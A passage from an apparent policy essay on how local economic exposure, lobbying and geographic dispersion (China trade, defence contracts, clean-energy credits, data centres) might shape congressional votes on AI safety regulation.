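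Democrats and members who had won narrowly gave constituents' losses more weight. The journal version of *Did U.S. Politicians Expect the China Shock?* reports in an appendix that a vote for China reduced an incumbent's later vote share, with larger losses in districts where Chinese imports had recently grown most. This supports Feigenbaum and Hall's account, in which incumbents voted for protection to stay in office.

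An effect of 4 points is small for any one member but can matter in a tight vote. If half of the House came from more exposed districts, a bill would lose about nine votes. But ideology counted for about four or five times as much as geography, even on an issue where the local losses were large and members could partly foresee them. The simple model of AI safety votes, in which legislators weigh only their district's gains and losses, leaves out ideology, which was the larger influence in this case.

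### Places that gained

AI hubs resemble the winners from trade more than the losers, and researchers have studied the winners less. Che and colleagues cite two studies that cover winners as well as losers. Jensen, Quinn and Weymouth (2017) found that votes for incumbent presidents rise with growing US exports and fall with growing imports, so gains from trade seem to help whoever is in office, even if that person had little to do with them. Conconi, Facchini and Zanardi (2012) found that a district's import and export exposure both influenced how its member of Congress voted on giving the president authority to negotiate trade deals.

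Local booms can also favour a particular party. *Voter Preferences and Political Change* (Fedaseyeu, Gilje and Strahan, 2015) studied places where new drilling methods had opened up oil and gas in shale rock. After the boom, Republicans won a larger share of the vote there, and the probability that a Republican would unseat a Democrat doubled. An obvious explanation is that people who earn money from an industry come to favour the party friendlier to it.

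San Francisco has just elected Scott Wiener, who wants to regulate AI. If AI affected politics the way shale did, the city would be turning against politicians like him. The comparison is loose, because a drilling boom can transform a small rural economy, while most San Franciscans have no direct share in AI's gains. Neither party is clearly the pro-AI party, so a voter who wanted to protect the industry would also have trouble choosing between them.

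### How far the pattern carries over to AI

The trade exposure formula is easy to adapt to AI, and Muro and colleagues built their county AI scores in the same way, with occupations in place of industries. But the trade formula uses import growth that had already happened, while the AI scores use the tasks that people give to an AI model, so a county can have a high AI score and no layoffs.

AI may displace workers faster than Chinese imports did. Those imports surged for most of a decade, and exposed districts began to elect more Republicans only near the end of it. Digital Planet projects that AI's job losses will come within two to five years. A faster shock would be easier to notice and would give incumbents less time to adjust their positions. AI's job losses might also be harder to foresee. Bombardini and colleagues found that members of Congress predicted the China shock well in the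 early 1990s but less well around 2000, when China was entering new industries. AI companies keep extending their models to new tasks, so a legislator who relies on today's exposure map may misjudge where jobs will be lost.

Job losses from AI will probably provoke less of a reaction because they are harder to see. A plant closes on a particular day, and everyone in town knows it. The clearest evidence of harm from AI concerns young people whom firms have not hired, and local news doesn't cover jobs that were never advertised. The cause of job losses also matters. Margalit (2011), cited by Che and colleagues, found that voters respond more strongly to jobs lost to foreign competition than to jobs lost for other reasons.

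China was easy to blame because it was a foreign country and Congress voted every year through the 1990s on how to treat its goods. *From Tiananmen to outsourcing*, a study of congressional voting on China, found that legislators from hard-hit districts took more hostile positions towards the country. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that workers who lose out to machines have tended to blame trade and immigration for their insecurity, rather than the machines. It also notes that Andrew Yang built his 2020 presidential campaign around technological unemployment but attracted few voters.

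AI may differ from industrial robots in this respect because the public knows the names of the companies and the people who run them. Data centres also give that anger a local target, so the reaction to AI may appear first in votes on siting rules.

Autor and colleagues think that trade had such strong political effects because it hit a limited set of places and workers, who responded with "concentrated vehemence". They point out that earlier technological change affected wealthy professional cities as well as factory towns. AI looks more like that earlier change, because exposed office jobs are spread across every state. A wave of losses would therefore give many legislators a mild reason to act, but few would have an urgent one.

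The trade shock's winners and losers also lived in different districts. Before the vote on China's permanent trade status, Eva Clayton, a Democrat who represented eastern North Carolina, asked, "must eastern North Carolina lose in order for the Research Triangle to gain?" The Triangle, around Raleigh and Durham, is a centre of technology firms and universities. AI's winners and losers may live in the same county. A Santa Clara engineer whose shares have soared and a copywriter who has lost her clients can have the same representative, who hears from both. A study of county averages might find no effect even if both had changed their votes, because the changes could offset each other.

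Members of Congress from hard-hit districts changed their votes only on trade bills, which is the finding most relevant to safety rules. If AI followed the same pattern, job losses would change votes on bills about AI and work, such as retraining or taxes on automation, but might not change votes on requiring developers to test their models for dangerous abilities. Safety advocates therefore may not be able to rely on layoffs to produce a majority for audits, unless a single bill covers both jobs and safety or voters come to see them as one problem.

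The loss of moderates could be a further obstacle, because a bill that needs 60 votes in the Senate usually needs a deal between the parties. Autor and colleagues studied the House, not the Senate, but if an economic shock replaced moderate senators with more partisan ones, such a deal would be harder to reach, even if more voters wanted one.

### Early studies of AI exposure and politics

Few studies have directly tested whether AI exposure changes votes. The one by Antoniades and colleagues is closest in design to the trade research. They measured how much the share of job ads asking for AI skills had grown in each occupation and county, and weighted each occupation by its share of the county's jobs in about 2009. They treated the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 as a surprise that increased demand for these skills, and compared the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections.

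A rise of about 0.1 percentage points in the AI share of job vacancies added 3.4 points to the Democratic vote share. The effect was about 5 points in Republican-leaning counties and about 2 in Democratic strongholds. The researchers say this happened because moderate voters rewarded the party in the White House for a stronger local economy, and because the new jobs attracted educated workers, who tend to vote Democratic. They also checked that robots, import competition and Covid-19 did not explain the result.

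Job advertisements identify places where AI is creating work, so the study covers places that gain from AI. It supports Jensen, Quinn and Weymouth's finding that growth helps incumbents, but a Democrat was president in 2024, so this election alone cannot show how much of the Democrats' gain came from being in office and how much from being on the left. The next presidential election will be more informative, because the incumbent party will be Republican. The effect is also surprisingly large. It is more than three times the China shock's effect on the difference in presidential votes between more and less exposed counties, though the change in hiring looks tiny. Part of the effect may arise because places with more AI job advertisements were moving towards the Democrats for other reasons.

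In Western Europe, workers who benefit from AI may be moving the other way politically. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* reports that workers in more exposed occupations are less supportive of redistribution, the left and the populist right, and more supportive of the mainstream right. The paper suggests this is because these workers expect AI to raise their wages. Neither study found the shift to the populist right that research on robots would predict, but neither measured people who had lost their jobs to AI.

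American evidence on attitudes mostly concerns differences between the parties. Bloom and Makridis (2026) found in *The Politics of AI* that Democrats work in more exposed occupations, and that jobs and skills explain the differences in how the two parties' supporters use AI. The exception is fear of losing a job to AI. Democrats and Republicans showed no clear difference through 2025, but a gap of 4.2 percentage points had opened by early 2026. Fortune (2026) went further and linked AI exposure to the voters behind Zohran Mamdani, New York's democratic socialist mayor, while acknowledging that the causality is contested.

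Support for regulation seems to depend on other things. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found more support among people who see AI as a high risk or know more about it. Political ideology and trust in government made no difference. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, with extra samples in five Republican states and Michigan. Most supported strong measures to regulate AI companies and said they were willing to vote against candidates over the issue. The institute has campaigned on the harms of AI, and people may not act on what they tell a pollster, but the results suggest that demand for rules extends well beyond the Democratic counties where exposure is highest.

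When legislators propose responses to AI, they mostly favour faster adoption. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) analysed 1.5 million speeches in 33 national parliaments from 2023 to 2026. Even in 2026, fewer than 1% were about AI and work. Of the responses that speakers proposed, 55% were about investment and adoption, 22% about regulation or restriction, and only 2% about compensating workers who lose out. Radical-right parties, which often do well among workers exposed to automation, sided with the mainstream right in favour of adoption. The radical left supported restriction most clearly.

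Chueri and Törnberg also found that parties in government were more likely to describe AI as an opportunity, and opposition parties to describe it as a threat, after controlling for ideology and country. Opposition parties have less to lose by attacking a technology that the government is promoting, so they are the most likely to take up the issue if AI causes local job losses, as Republicans did with trade under a Democratic president after 2010.

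## How an industry based in a few districts can win or lose a majority

The China shock affected Congress through voters who had lost jobs and tax revenue. AI companies, their staff and their shareholders have gains to protect, but they are few and many of them are in the same few districts. If only the number of districts that benefit mattered, they should lose almost any vote in the House. Economists and political scientists have described several ways such a group can still win, and geography hardly matters in some of them.

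### Why a few companies organise and millions of people don't

The economist Mancur Olson argued in the 1960s that small groups with large stakes lobby better than big groups with small ones. If an industry defeats a rule, every company in it benefits, including those that paid nothing towards the campaign, so each would rather leave the bill to the others. A company with a large enough stake will pay anyway. Let V be the industry's total gain from winning, C the cost of the campaign and F one company's share of the gain. The company comes out ahead, even if it pays for everything itself, when

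F × V > C, or equivalently F > C/V

Suppose that defeating a safety rule would save AI companies $10 billion a year and that the campaign against it costs $200 million. The campaign costs 2% of one year's savings, so any company that would bear more than 2% of the rule's cost has reason to fund the whole campaign. If the rule would prevent $13.05 billion of expected harm a year, the benefit is only about $39 a year per American, so few people on the other side have a comparable reason to pay.

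Large groups can lobby well if they are already organized for another purpose. Olson's examples were trade unions, which bargain over wages, and the American Medical Association, which helped doctors defend themselves against malpractice suits. An office worker who fears for her job therefore has a better chance of being heard if she belongs to a union or a professional body.

The inequality also applies to a company that wants the rule. Anthropic has a large enough stake to fund the other side, and it provides much of the money for the group that spent $3 million supporting Scott Wiener.

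### Legislators who count only their own district

Olson's theory explains who turns up to lobby. It doesn't explain why a member from a district without AI companies should listen. Weingast, Shepsle and Johnsen (1981) started from the member instead. When Congress pays for a bridge, one district gets the bridge and taxpayers in all n districts share the cost. A member who cares only about that district will want a bigger bridge until

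local benefit of the last dollar spent = 1/n of a dollar

With 435 districts, that is less than a quarter of a cent. For the country as a whole, spending should stop when the last dollar brings only a dollar of benefit.

In Knight's (2003) model, from *Parochial Interests and the Centralized Provision of Local Public Goods*, a member votes for a spending package if the district's benefit exceeds its share of the tax. With a safety rule, the cost is local and the benefit is national. A member whose district bore the whole $10 billion annual cost would count all of that cost but only 1/435 of the benefit, so the rule would have to prevent more than $4.35 trillion of harm a year to win that member's vote.

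Knight tested the theory on a 1998 House vote. An amendment to remove 1,653 local transport projects, worth $9.5 billion, from a larger bill failed by 79 votes to 337. The amendment dealt only with spending, and a single tax on petrol paid for the projects, so Knight could estimate what each district stood to gain and pay. A large increase in a district's projects (one standard deviation) raised the chance that its member would vote to keep the projects by 16 percentage points. An increase of one standard deviation in the district's tax cost lowered that chance by 7 points, but this effect became statistically insignificant in several of his checks.

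Republicans were much less willing to defend the projects, regardless of where the money went. Districts with a member on the committee that wrote the bill received nearly three times as much money as other districts, and every committee member voted to keep the projects.

### Governments that weigh contributions against welfare

Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, left districts out altogether. In their model of trade policy, each organised industry offers the government contributions that depend on the policy it chooses. The government then picks the policy that maximises

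G = aW + C

where W is the general welfare, C is now the total of contributions, and a is how much the government values a dollar of welfare compared with a dollar of contributions. Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2008), in *Is Protection Really for Sale?*, explain what a lobby must pay to get its way. It has to leave the government as well off as if the lobby had stayed at home. If no other lobby takes part, the price is a times the welfare that its preferred policy destroys.

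The safety rule above prevents $13.05 billion of harm a year at a cost of $10 billion, so it adds $3.05 billion to welfare. Blocking it would cost the industry a × $3.05 billion, and the industry would pay at most the $10 billion it saves, so it could block the rule only if a is below about 3.3. Goldberg and Maggi, in a test also titled *Protection for Sale*, estimated from American trade barriers in 1983 that a was between 50 and 88. If a is 50, the industry could afford to block only a rule with a net benefit below $200 million a year.

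That result is probably too comforting. Imai and colleagues object that contributions may buy access to politicians rather than policies. They also argue that the earlier tests misclassified which industries were politically organised, and that the data may not support the model once industries are better classified. The model is harder to apply to AI, because economists can estimate what a tariff costs consumers, but nobody knows W for a law that might prevent a disaster. A lobby that persuades legislators that the danger is small can block the law with smaller contributions.

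### A worked vote count

The same rule can win or lose in the House depending on where its costs fall. Its $13.05 billion benefit comes to $30 million for each of the 435 districts. Suppose every member votes for the rule if their district gains on balance.

In Case A, the whole cost falls on ten hub districts, at $1 billion each. The other 425 districts gain, and the rule passes 425 to 10.

In Case B, the hubs bear $2 billion of the cost. The other $8 billion falls on 222 other districts that host data centres, because companies respond to the rule by building less. Each host district loses about $36 million in wages, contracts and tax revenue, which is $6 million more than the value of the protection it receives. The hosts vote with the hubs, and the rule fails 232 to 203. The country's total costs and benefits are the same as in Case A.

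In Case C, the data centres are in the same places, but residents believe they raise power bills and strain the water supply. Less building is therefore a second benefit of the rule, so the 222 members from host districts vote for it, and it again passes by 425 to 10.

The number of districts an industry reaches can thus matter more than its size, but reaching more districts helps it only up to a point. If the $10 billion loss were spread evenly over all 435 districts, each would lose $23 million and gain $30 million, and the rule would pass unanimously. An evenly spread loss defeats the rule only if it covers between 218 and 333 districts, because with fewer the losing districts are a minority, and with more each district gains more than it loses.

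The majority in Case B is also fragile. Supporters of the rule need 15 of the hosts to change sides, and side payments of a little over $6 million a year to each would be enough. The total would be less than $100 million a year, under 1% of what the rule costs the industry. Without any payment, a host would change sides if its residents thought the nuisance cost them more than about $8 each a year.

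The results differ in the Senate. Suppose that all ten hubs are in California and that senators weigh the total gains and losses of their state. Case A then passes by 98 to 2. In Case B, suppose that hosts make up about half the districts in every state with more than one. The other districts' gains outweigh the hosts' losses in all of those states except California, where the hubs' losses make the total negative. Six states have a single district, and if three of those are hosts, their senators also vote against the rule. It passes the Senate by 92 to 8, though it loses in the House.

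An industry could do better in the Senate with a smaller geographic presence. In Case D, about $8.3 billion of the cost falls on the hubs and $1.7 billion on the 20 least populous states, which have 46 House districts between them. The rule passes the House easily but gets 58 votes in the Senate, two short of the 60 needed to end debate.

| Case | Where the $10 billion falls | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
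| A | Ten hub districts | 425–10 for | 98–2 for |
| B | Hubs and 222 hosts that value their data centres | 232–203 against | 92–8 for |
| C | As B, but hosts regard data centres as a burden | 425–10 for | at least 98 for |
| D | Hubs and the 20 least populous states | 379–56 for | 58–42 for, short of 60 |

The industry can block the rule in the House only if the rule would cause more than $6.2 billion of losses outside the hubs, in the right districts. In the Senate, the losses would need to be about $1.4 billion, in the right states.

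Real members of Congress won't vote by this arithmetic. In the votes on trade with China, ideology counted for four or five times as much as local exposure, and a net loss of $8 per resident would hardly persuade a member in a safe seat to vote against their party. Members also have to know about the loss. A company has every reason to tell them about a cancelled building, but nobody in the district will ever see the estimate of $30 million in protection. Control of the agenda may matter most, since a committee chair can save all 435 members from having to vote on the rule by never scheduling it.

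Case B also assumes that a safety rule slows construction. A law that limits how much compute a developer may use could well do that, but a law that requires developers to test their models and report accidents might not eliminate any jobs in New Carlisle.

### Reaching beyond the hub

An industry facing a defeat like Case A can try to turn it into Case B by spreading its sites across more districts. AI companies have already spread widely, with data centres operating in most congressional districts, though they chose the locations mainly for land and electricity. They risk ending up in Case C, with a grievance against them in 222 more districts.

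An industry can give money to lawmakers whose districts have no stake in it. After the defence company Northrop Grumman won the contract for a new American bomber in 2015, the Center for Public Integrity's *New strategic bomber contract awarded after millions of dollars worth of lobbying* found that the company and its employees had given $4.6 million to the campaigns and political committees of 224 lawmakers, or about $20,500 each. Those sums are small beside the price of a bomber, which fits the view that contributions get donors a hearing more often than a vote.

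Even in districts where it has no presence, the industry can argue that a rule would harm the whole country by slowing growth or letting China take the lead. If members came to believe that these harms would cost the nation more than $13.05 billion a year, spread evenly across districts, every district would appear to lose, and even Case A would end in a unanimous vote against the rule. Such claims are easy to make and difficult to check. Safety advocates can also argue from national harm, because a stolen or uncontrolled model would threaten national security.

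There is some reason to think members respond to such arguments. Most research on defence votes has looked only at whether constituents earn money from military contracts. *Economic interests and congressional voting on security issues* (2008), which examines key Senate votes from 1947 to 2000, argues that this is too narrow because constituents also have an economic stake in the broader goals of security policy.

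### Weapons with parts from everywhere

For decades, defence contractors have spread their work across so many districts that Congress finds a weapon hard to cancel, a tactic Spinney calls "political engineering" in *Defense Power Games*. Opalo (2015), in *Political Engineering and Defense Contracts in the United States*, quotes the journalist James Fallows as saying that a $10 million contract in one district wins one representative's support, and two $5 million contracts in two districts are twice as good. Suppliers in more than 90 districts made parts for the F-35 fighter jet.

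Spreading money across states seems to go with larger budgets. In *Samuelson Meets Federalism*, Brueckner, Craig and Lee (2019) studied 2,627 federal grant programmes between 1983 and 2010. When a programme's spending was 1% less concentrated among states, its total budget was about 1.3% larger. The figure fell by two thirds once they allowed for the number of states that received any money. The study covered grants, not weapons, and the cause could run the other way, since a larger budget could allow a programme to reach more states.

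The evidence on individual votes is weaker. Ray (1981), in *Defense Department Spending and "Hawkish" Voting in the House of Representatives*, reviewed earlier studies and found that military spending in a state correlated only weakly with its senators' support for the military, and that party and ideology may have mattered more. He also described Robert Leggett, a California Democrat who was one of the members of his committee most eager to cut military spending. Leggett still fought for the naval shipyard and air base that his constituents relied on, and said he would not end a submarine contract that employed 8,000 of them.

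The political scientist Rebecca Thorpe argues in *The American Warfare State* that the same defence money matters far more where there is little other industry, and she thinks earlier researchers looked for an effect in too many places. She told the University of Washington (2014), in *Rebecca Thorpe studies military spending in new book The American Warfare State*, that she had mapped the sites of major military companies and found a subset of members with a powerful interest in continued spending. On her account, a map of contracts would overstate a contractor's support, because a large city with one small supplier would look the same on it as a town that depends on a weapons plant.

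The F-22, another fighter jet, had suppliers in 44 states, according to its maker Lockheed Martin. In July 2009 the Senate voted 58 to 40 to remove $1.75 billion for seven more F-22s. Only 12 senators came from states without a supplier, so at least 46 of the 58 who voted for the cut came from states with one. *Veto Threat Spurs F-22 Cuts* (Ensign) describes the dispute.

Local stakes shaped the opposition. The Washington Times (2009) reported that members of both parties with home-state interests in the jet fought the cut. They included Saxby Chambliss, a Republican from Georgia, where Lockheed assembled the jet, and Christopher Dodd, a Democrat from Connecticut, where another company made its engines. Chambliss had earlier won the funding in committee by 13 votes to 11. His side warned of lost local jobs and weaker national defences.

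The F-22 is a poor test of how much protection suppliers in 44 states can give, for two reasons. President Obama had threatened to veto the bill, and as many as 15 Republicans joined the Democrats who backed him, according to NBC New York's *Obama agenda gets a lift with F-22 win*. Lockheed also barely lobbied before the vote, because the Pentagon's plan protected all 2,443 of the F-35s it hoped to sell, according to the Lexington Institute's *Lockheed Lobbyists Bystanders in F-22 Vote* (2009). Having suppliers in many states gives an aeroplane limited protection if the main contractor would rather keep a different one.

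In most respects, data centres give an industry less leverage over legislators than weapons plants do. The submarine that Leggett defended employed 8,000 people, while Meta promised at least 500 permanent jobs at its $10 billion site in Louisiana. Cancelling a weapon ends the work on it, but a data centre can keep running after its owner is required to publish a safety plan. Members who represent places with data centres may therefore behave as Leggett did, defending the site and its tax revenue while voting as they please on testing and audits. Thorpe's argument suggests that the most likely exceptions are in poor rural counties where one data centre pays much of the property tax. A few such counties in thinly populated states could matter in the Senate.

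## What climate policy shows about local investment and political support

The Inflation Reduction Act, which Democrats passed in 2022, gave tax credits to companies that generated clean electricity or made products such as batteries and solar panels. Its supporters expected the people who gained from the new factories and wind farms to defend the credits, even if Republicans took power. Republicans won the White House and both chambers of Congress in 2024, and the following July they cut the credits back. Researchers have studied both the vote to cut the credits and the election before it, so the law offers the closest completed test of whether placing an investment in a district builds political support.

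Districts with Republican representatives had received $223 billion, or 77%, of the $289 billion invested in clean technology facilities since late 2022, according to a Clean Investment Monitor count reported by Latitude Media. The monitor is a project of the research firm Rhodium Group and MIT. Companies had announced far more investment than they had made. Texas's 36th District, for example, had seen only 4% of a planned $16.5 billion.

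### A forecast and a vote

*Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy subsidies?* (Mihan and Fankhauser, January 2025) named 32 House Republicans who might vote against a large-scale repeal. Fourteen had signed a letter in August 2024 asking the Speaker to keep the credits. The other 18 scored highly on a scale that combined clean energy investment in their district, the competitiveness of their seat and their record on environmental votes. Republicans had a majority of three at most, so a few defectors could have stopped the repeal. But Mihan and Fankhauser warned that party leaders might force even the signatories to vote for it. Neil Chatterjee, a former Republican energy regulator quoted in Grist, was more confident and had written that repeal was "extremely unlikely".

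In March, 21 House Republicans wrote to defend the credits, and in May, 14 of them repeated the point in a joint statement. A week later the House passed the budget bill that cut the credits by 215 votes to 214, so one changed vote would have defeated it. Thirteen of the 14 voted for the bill, and the other missed the vote but had intended to support it, according to Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA*. Time's *House Republicans' 'Big Beautiful Bill' Might Kill Jobs* cites a Rhodium Group estimate that the 14 members' districts could lose $40 billion in investment and 43,000 jobs.

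The Senate amended the bill and passed it 51 to 50. The House passed the amended bill on July 3 by 218 to 214, with nobody absent, according to the Clerk of the House. If two more Republicans had voted no, the vote would have tied, and a tie defeats a bill. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that only two Republicans voted no, Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania. Only Fitzpatrick was on the list of 32, and the other 31 on the list voted yes.

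Fitzpatrick was on the list because of his environmental record. The forecast showed no clean energy investment in his district, and he said he voted against the bill because of the Senate's changes to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The other members on the list, whose districts did have investment, all voted for the bill. So did Rudy Yakym, whose Indiana district contains Amazon's campus near New Carlisle and had $5.9 billion in clean energy projects.

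The credits were a small part of a bill that also contained President Trump's tax cuts and immigration policy. A Republican who wanted to save a battery plant had to defeat the whole bill, and Inside Climate News reported that the energy provisions were an afterthought in the floor debate. The previous year, with less at stake, more than 100 House Republicans had helped defeat, 323 to 99, an amendment that would have weakened the climate law. E&E News noted that trade groups had lobbied hard against it. Some of those Republicans may have opposed the amendment on its merits, but it is hard to see why they would have valued their local projects less a year later.

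Local industries may have had more influence on the details of the 2025 law. House leaders calmed some of the 21 letter-writers by keeping credits for biofuels. The Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) shows that the cuts were uneven. To qualify for credits, wind and solar projects had to start construction by early July 2026 or begin producing electricity before 2028, while other clean sources can get full credit if they start construction by the end of 2033. The credit for existing nuclear plants barely changed, the credit for capturing and reusing carbon rose by about 40%, and producers of coal for steelmaking gained a credit. Many of the favoured businesses were already operating when Congress voted, but they were also in the parts of the energy industry that Republicans tend to prefer, so the pattern could reflect lobbying,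 ideology or both.

### Whether voters rewarded the investment

Members might have held out if they had seen voters reward the party that brought the projects. Most studies of the 2024 election found no such reward. They generally use a difference-in-differences design, which compares how voting changed in places that received investment with how it changed in similar places that did not. The method assumes that, without the investment, voting would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

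*Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (Miao, Finnegan and Andersson, 2026) compared presidential, congressional and governors' races in counties that received investment with those in other counties, weighted to resemble them. *Big Investments, No Electoral Reward* matched counties where companies had announced low-carbon factories with similar counties and measured the Democrats' share of the two-party presidential vote. Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up* compared how individuals voted for president in counties with and without new clean energy factories.

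Li (2025), in *Unrequited Love*, studied the law's bonus for renewable projects in "energy communities", places that depend on fossil fuels. A metropolitan area could qualify if coal, oil and gas provided at least 0.17% of its jobs and its unemployment rate was at or above the national average. Li used a regression discontinuity, which compares places just above and just below a cut-off because they should otherwise be similar.

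Pike (2025), in *Deindustrialization, Decarbonization and Climate Investment*, studied 993 counties where companies had at least announced a project. He compared counties within this group where construction had begun by November 2024 with those where it had not, which removes some of the difference between places that attract investors and places that don't. He also identified 345 "doubly pressured" counties, which ranked in the top half of his sample for both exposure to Chinese imports and carbon emissions.

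| Study | Effect on the Democrats' vote share in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | No consistent gain or loss in any type of race |
| *Big Investments, No Electoral Reward* | +0.15 points (95% confidence interval −0.10 to +0.41) |
| Kleinman Center | Close to zero |
| Li, energy-community bonus | −0.39 points (−0.78 to −0.02) |
| Pike, all counties | About +1 point, not statistically significant |
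| Pike, doubly pressured counties | +2 to +3 points |

*Industrial Policy Projects Boosted Harris and Hurt Trump in the 2024 Election*, from Center for American Progress Action, a think tank close to the Democrats, also found only slight gains. It counted roads, bridges and microchip plants as well.

Pike's result for the doubly pressured counties is compatible with the other results, since a gain in a third of the counties could disappear in an average. The trade research gives some reason to believe it, because these counties had lost factories to Chinese competition and a new plant could look like a reversal of the decline. In Michigan, Pike also found that precincts closer to a project voted more Democratic, but only in doubly pressured counties. Still, a second study needs to confirm a finding about one subgroup, and the gain mostly meant that these counties swung less towards Trump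 than they otherwise would have.

Investment may change what people think of an industry without changing how they vote. Balkir (2026), in *Green Subsidies and Local Transitions*, compared energy communities, which received a subsidy bonus, with other counties that relied on fossil fuel jobs but did not receive it. The energy communities accumulated 33% more renewable energy capacity, and construction wages there rose by 7%. Support for state laws that require a minimum share of renewable energy rose by 5 percentage points, and by 10.5 points among Republicans who did not identify strongly with their party. Support for regulating carbon emissions, or for stricter enforcement of clean air and water laws, did not rise in the same way. If data centres had similar effects, residents might come to like them more without changing their views on AI safety rules.

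### Why the president got little credit

Voters can reward a politician for a factory only if they notice it and connect it with that politician. Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026), in *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns*, tested both steps with three national surveys of 5,026 adults in 2024. They measured how far each person lived from new projects and compared people within the same state. The closest fifth were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than the farthest fifth to say they had seen a new project. They were no more likely to hold the Biden administration responsible, though the surveys could rule out only increases of more than about 7 points.

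DeSmith's *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks* reports that 49% of people overall thought their governor was at least partly responsible for the projects, while 41% thought the same of Biden. Partisanship does not explain the gap, because Democrats were more likely than Republicans to credit their governor.

Gazmararian and colleagues think the explanation is what people heard. They collected statements about 327 clean energy factories and found that the share governors commented on was 17 percentage points higher than the share the White House commented on. Companies most often thanked governors and local officials. A company that expects to deal with both parties for decades has good reason not to thank only one. Republican governors commented on 59% of the projects in their states and never credited Biden.

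The Kleinman Center's researchers heard much the same in interviews near two Ford battery plants, in Calhoun County, Michigan, and Hardin County, Kentucky. Local leaders credited the states, which had paid for land and infrastructure, and many expected the plants to go ahead whatever Congress did. Building trades union leaders understood the federal role, but one struggled to persuade his members that Trump would roll back policies that helped them.

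Timing also favoured the opponents. The companies had not yet hired most of the plants' future workers, some of whom lived elsewhere, while people who disliked the Michigan project already lived next to it and could vote. In Marshall Township's August 2024 primary, three challengers who campaigned against the incumbents' support for the plant won by wide margins. Ford announced in December 2025 that it would move both plants away from electric vehicles and lay off many of the Kentucky workers, so the residents who had doubted the promises were partly right.

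### Where local industry did predict votes

A 2023 House vote shows local factories moving members across party lines. President Biden had suspended new tariffs on solar panels, and the House voted 221 to 201 to overturn his decision. CSIS's *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate* found that each solar factory in a Democrat's district more than doubled the likelihood that the member would vote for the tariffs. Twelve Democrats voted for them, and several said they wanted to protect American manufacturers. The resolution would have failed if those twelve had voted against it, though Biden later vetoed it.

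Solar installers, who wanted cheap imported panels, had no measurable effect on votes. Twelve defectors are too few to support a precise estimate, but the contrast with 2025 is still useful. The tariffs were voted on separately, so a Democrat could oppose the president on them without endangering the rest of his programme. The solar industry was divided, which CSIS thinks gave members room to back local interests without seeming to side with the other party. Being tough on China was also acceptable in both parties.

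Established polluters have had a steadier influence. *Who Governs Climate Change* (2025) studied the American Clean Energy and Security Act, a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions that the House passed in 2009. Members with more carbon-intensive firms in their districts were less likely to support it, and those with more clean technology firms were more likely to. Conservatives responded more strongly to local business than other members, although organised public opinion could weaken the effect. The result held when the study used the boom in shale drilling as an instrument for local industry.

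Cragg, Zhou and colleagues (2013), in *Carbon Geography*, found a similar pattern across several climate bills. Among members of Congress with the same ideology, those from districts with higher incomes or lower emissions per person were more likely to vote yes. Conservatives still consistently voted no, so geography mattered mostly at the margin, as it did in the votes on trade with China.

Members of Congress can also change how they campaign without changing how they vote. *When Climate Hits Home* found that Democrats from districts with many carbon-intensive jobs campaigned less on the environment but kept strong environmental records in Congress. It also found that Republicans from districts more vulnerable to climate disasters were more likely to support environmental legislation. The second finding suggests that local harm can lead a member to support regulation, but it offers AI safety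 advocates little help because nobody can say which districts a dangerous AI model would hurt most.

Existing jobs seem to win more political support than jobs a company has promised. Bombardini, in *Climate Politics in the United States*, finds that the Democratic vote share rises with local employment in the green transition. Several of the studies that found no political reward counted projects that companies had only announced or begun to build.

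### Which of these conditions hold for AI

Members of Congress can expect even less credit for data centres than Biden got for battery plants, because states and counties negotiate the tax breaks and governors announce the projects. A vote for a safety law also threatens local benefits less than a vote to cut subsidies, since a data centre can keep running under the law. If 31 Republicans would not vote against their party to protect subsidies that their districts were receiving, members from districts with data centres have little reason to do so over audits.

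How much permanent jobs matter depends on the size of the place. Meta's promise of 500 jobs in Richland Parish, which has about 20,000 people, is one job for every 40 residents. The Michigan battery plant promised one for every 78, and the Kentucky plant one for every 22. Few host communities are as small as Richland Parish, and 500 jobs would make little difference in a suburb. The Michigan case suggests that even a good ratio of jobs to residents will not protect local officials if opponents organise before workers arrive.

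Party discipline on AI safety currently looks more like it did on the solar tariffs than on the 2025 budget. The parties are close on AI safety in Newsweek's ratings and the industry is split over regulation, so members have room to follow local interests on a separate safety bill. They would lose that room if a president or a Speaker made AI rules a test of loyalty, or put the rules in a budget bill that the party had to pass. Members are closer to losing it on data centres, where the parties already differ sharply.

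AI companies in the Bay Area most resemble the established industries that swayed votes on climate, because they already have staff and shareholders there. The carbon studies suggest that the region's legislators would oppose rules that cost those companies money. Wiener and Khanna do not fit that prediction, perhaps because liberal legislators respond less to local business, or because a carbon cap threatened jobs in power stations and steel mills while a testing requirement threatens few jobs. Virginia is the data centre host most likely to behave like a coal district, because so many of its sites are already running and paying tax. Most other hosts are still considering promised investment.

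## Data centres: what host communities get, and the backlash of 2026

During 2026, local governments in hundreds of American counties restricted new data centres, and many did so before any company had publicly shown interest in their land. In November, voters opposed data centres in almost every local ballot question about them, and Democrats who had campaigned against data centres won statewide races in Republican territory. Residents are angry partly because companies and officials often settle much of the deal for a site before the public hears of the project.

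### The order of the bargain

A company begins by looking privately for land with a good power supply, because landowners would raise their prices if they knew who was buying, and opponents would have longer to organise. Officials hear about projects early. Mathur and Sharma (2026), in *Data centers are expensive, unpopular*, report that Susan Bourgeois got her first data centre pitch fifteen minutes after she became head of Louisiana's economic development agency. Miklian (2026), in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, describes developers working through consultants who specialise in choosing sites, and buying options on land, which give them the right to buy it later at an agreed price. Landowners are therefore the first in the community to gain.

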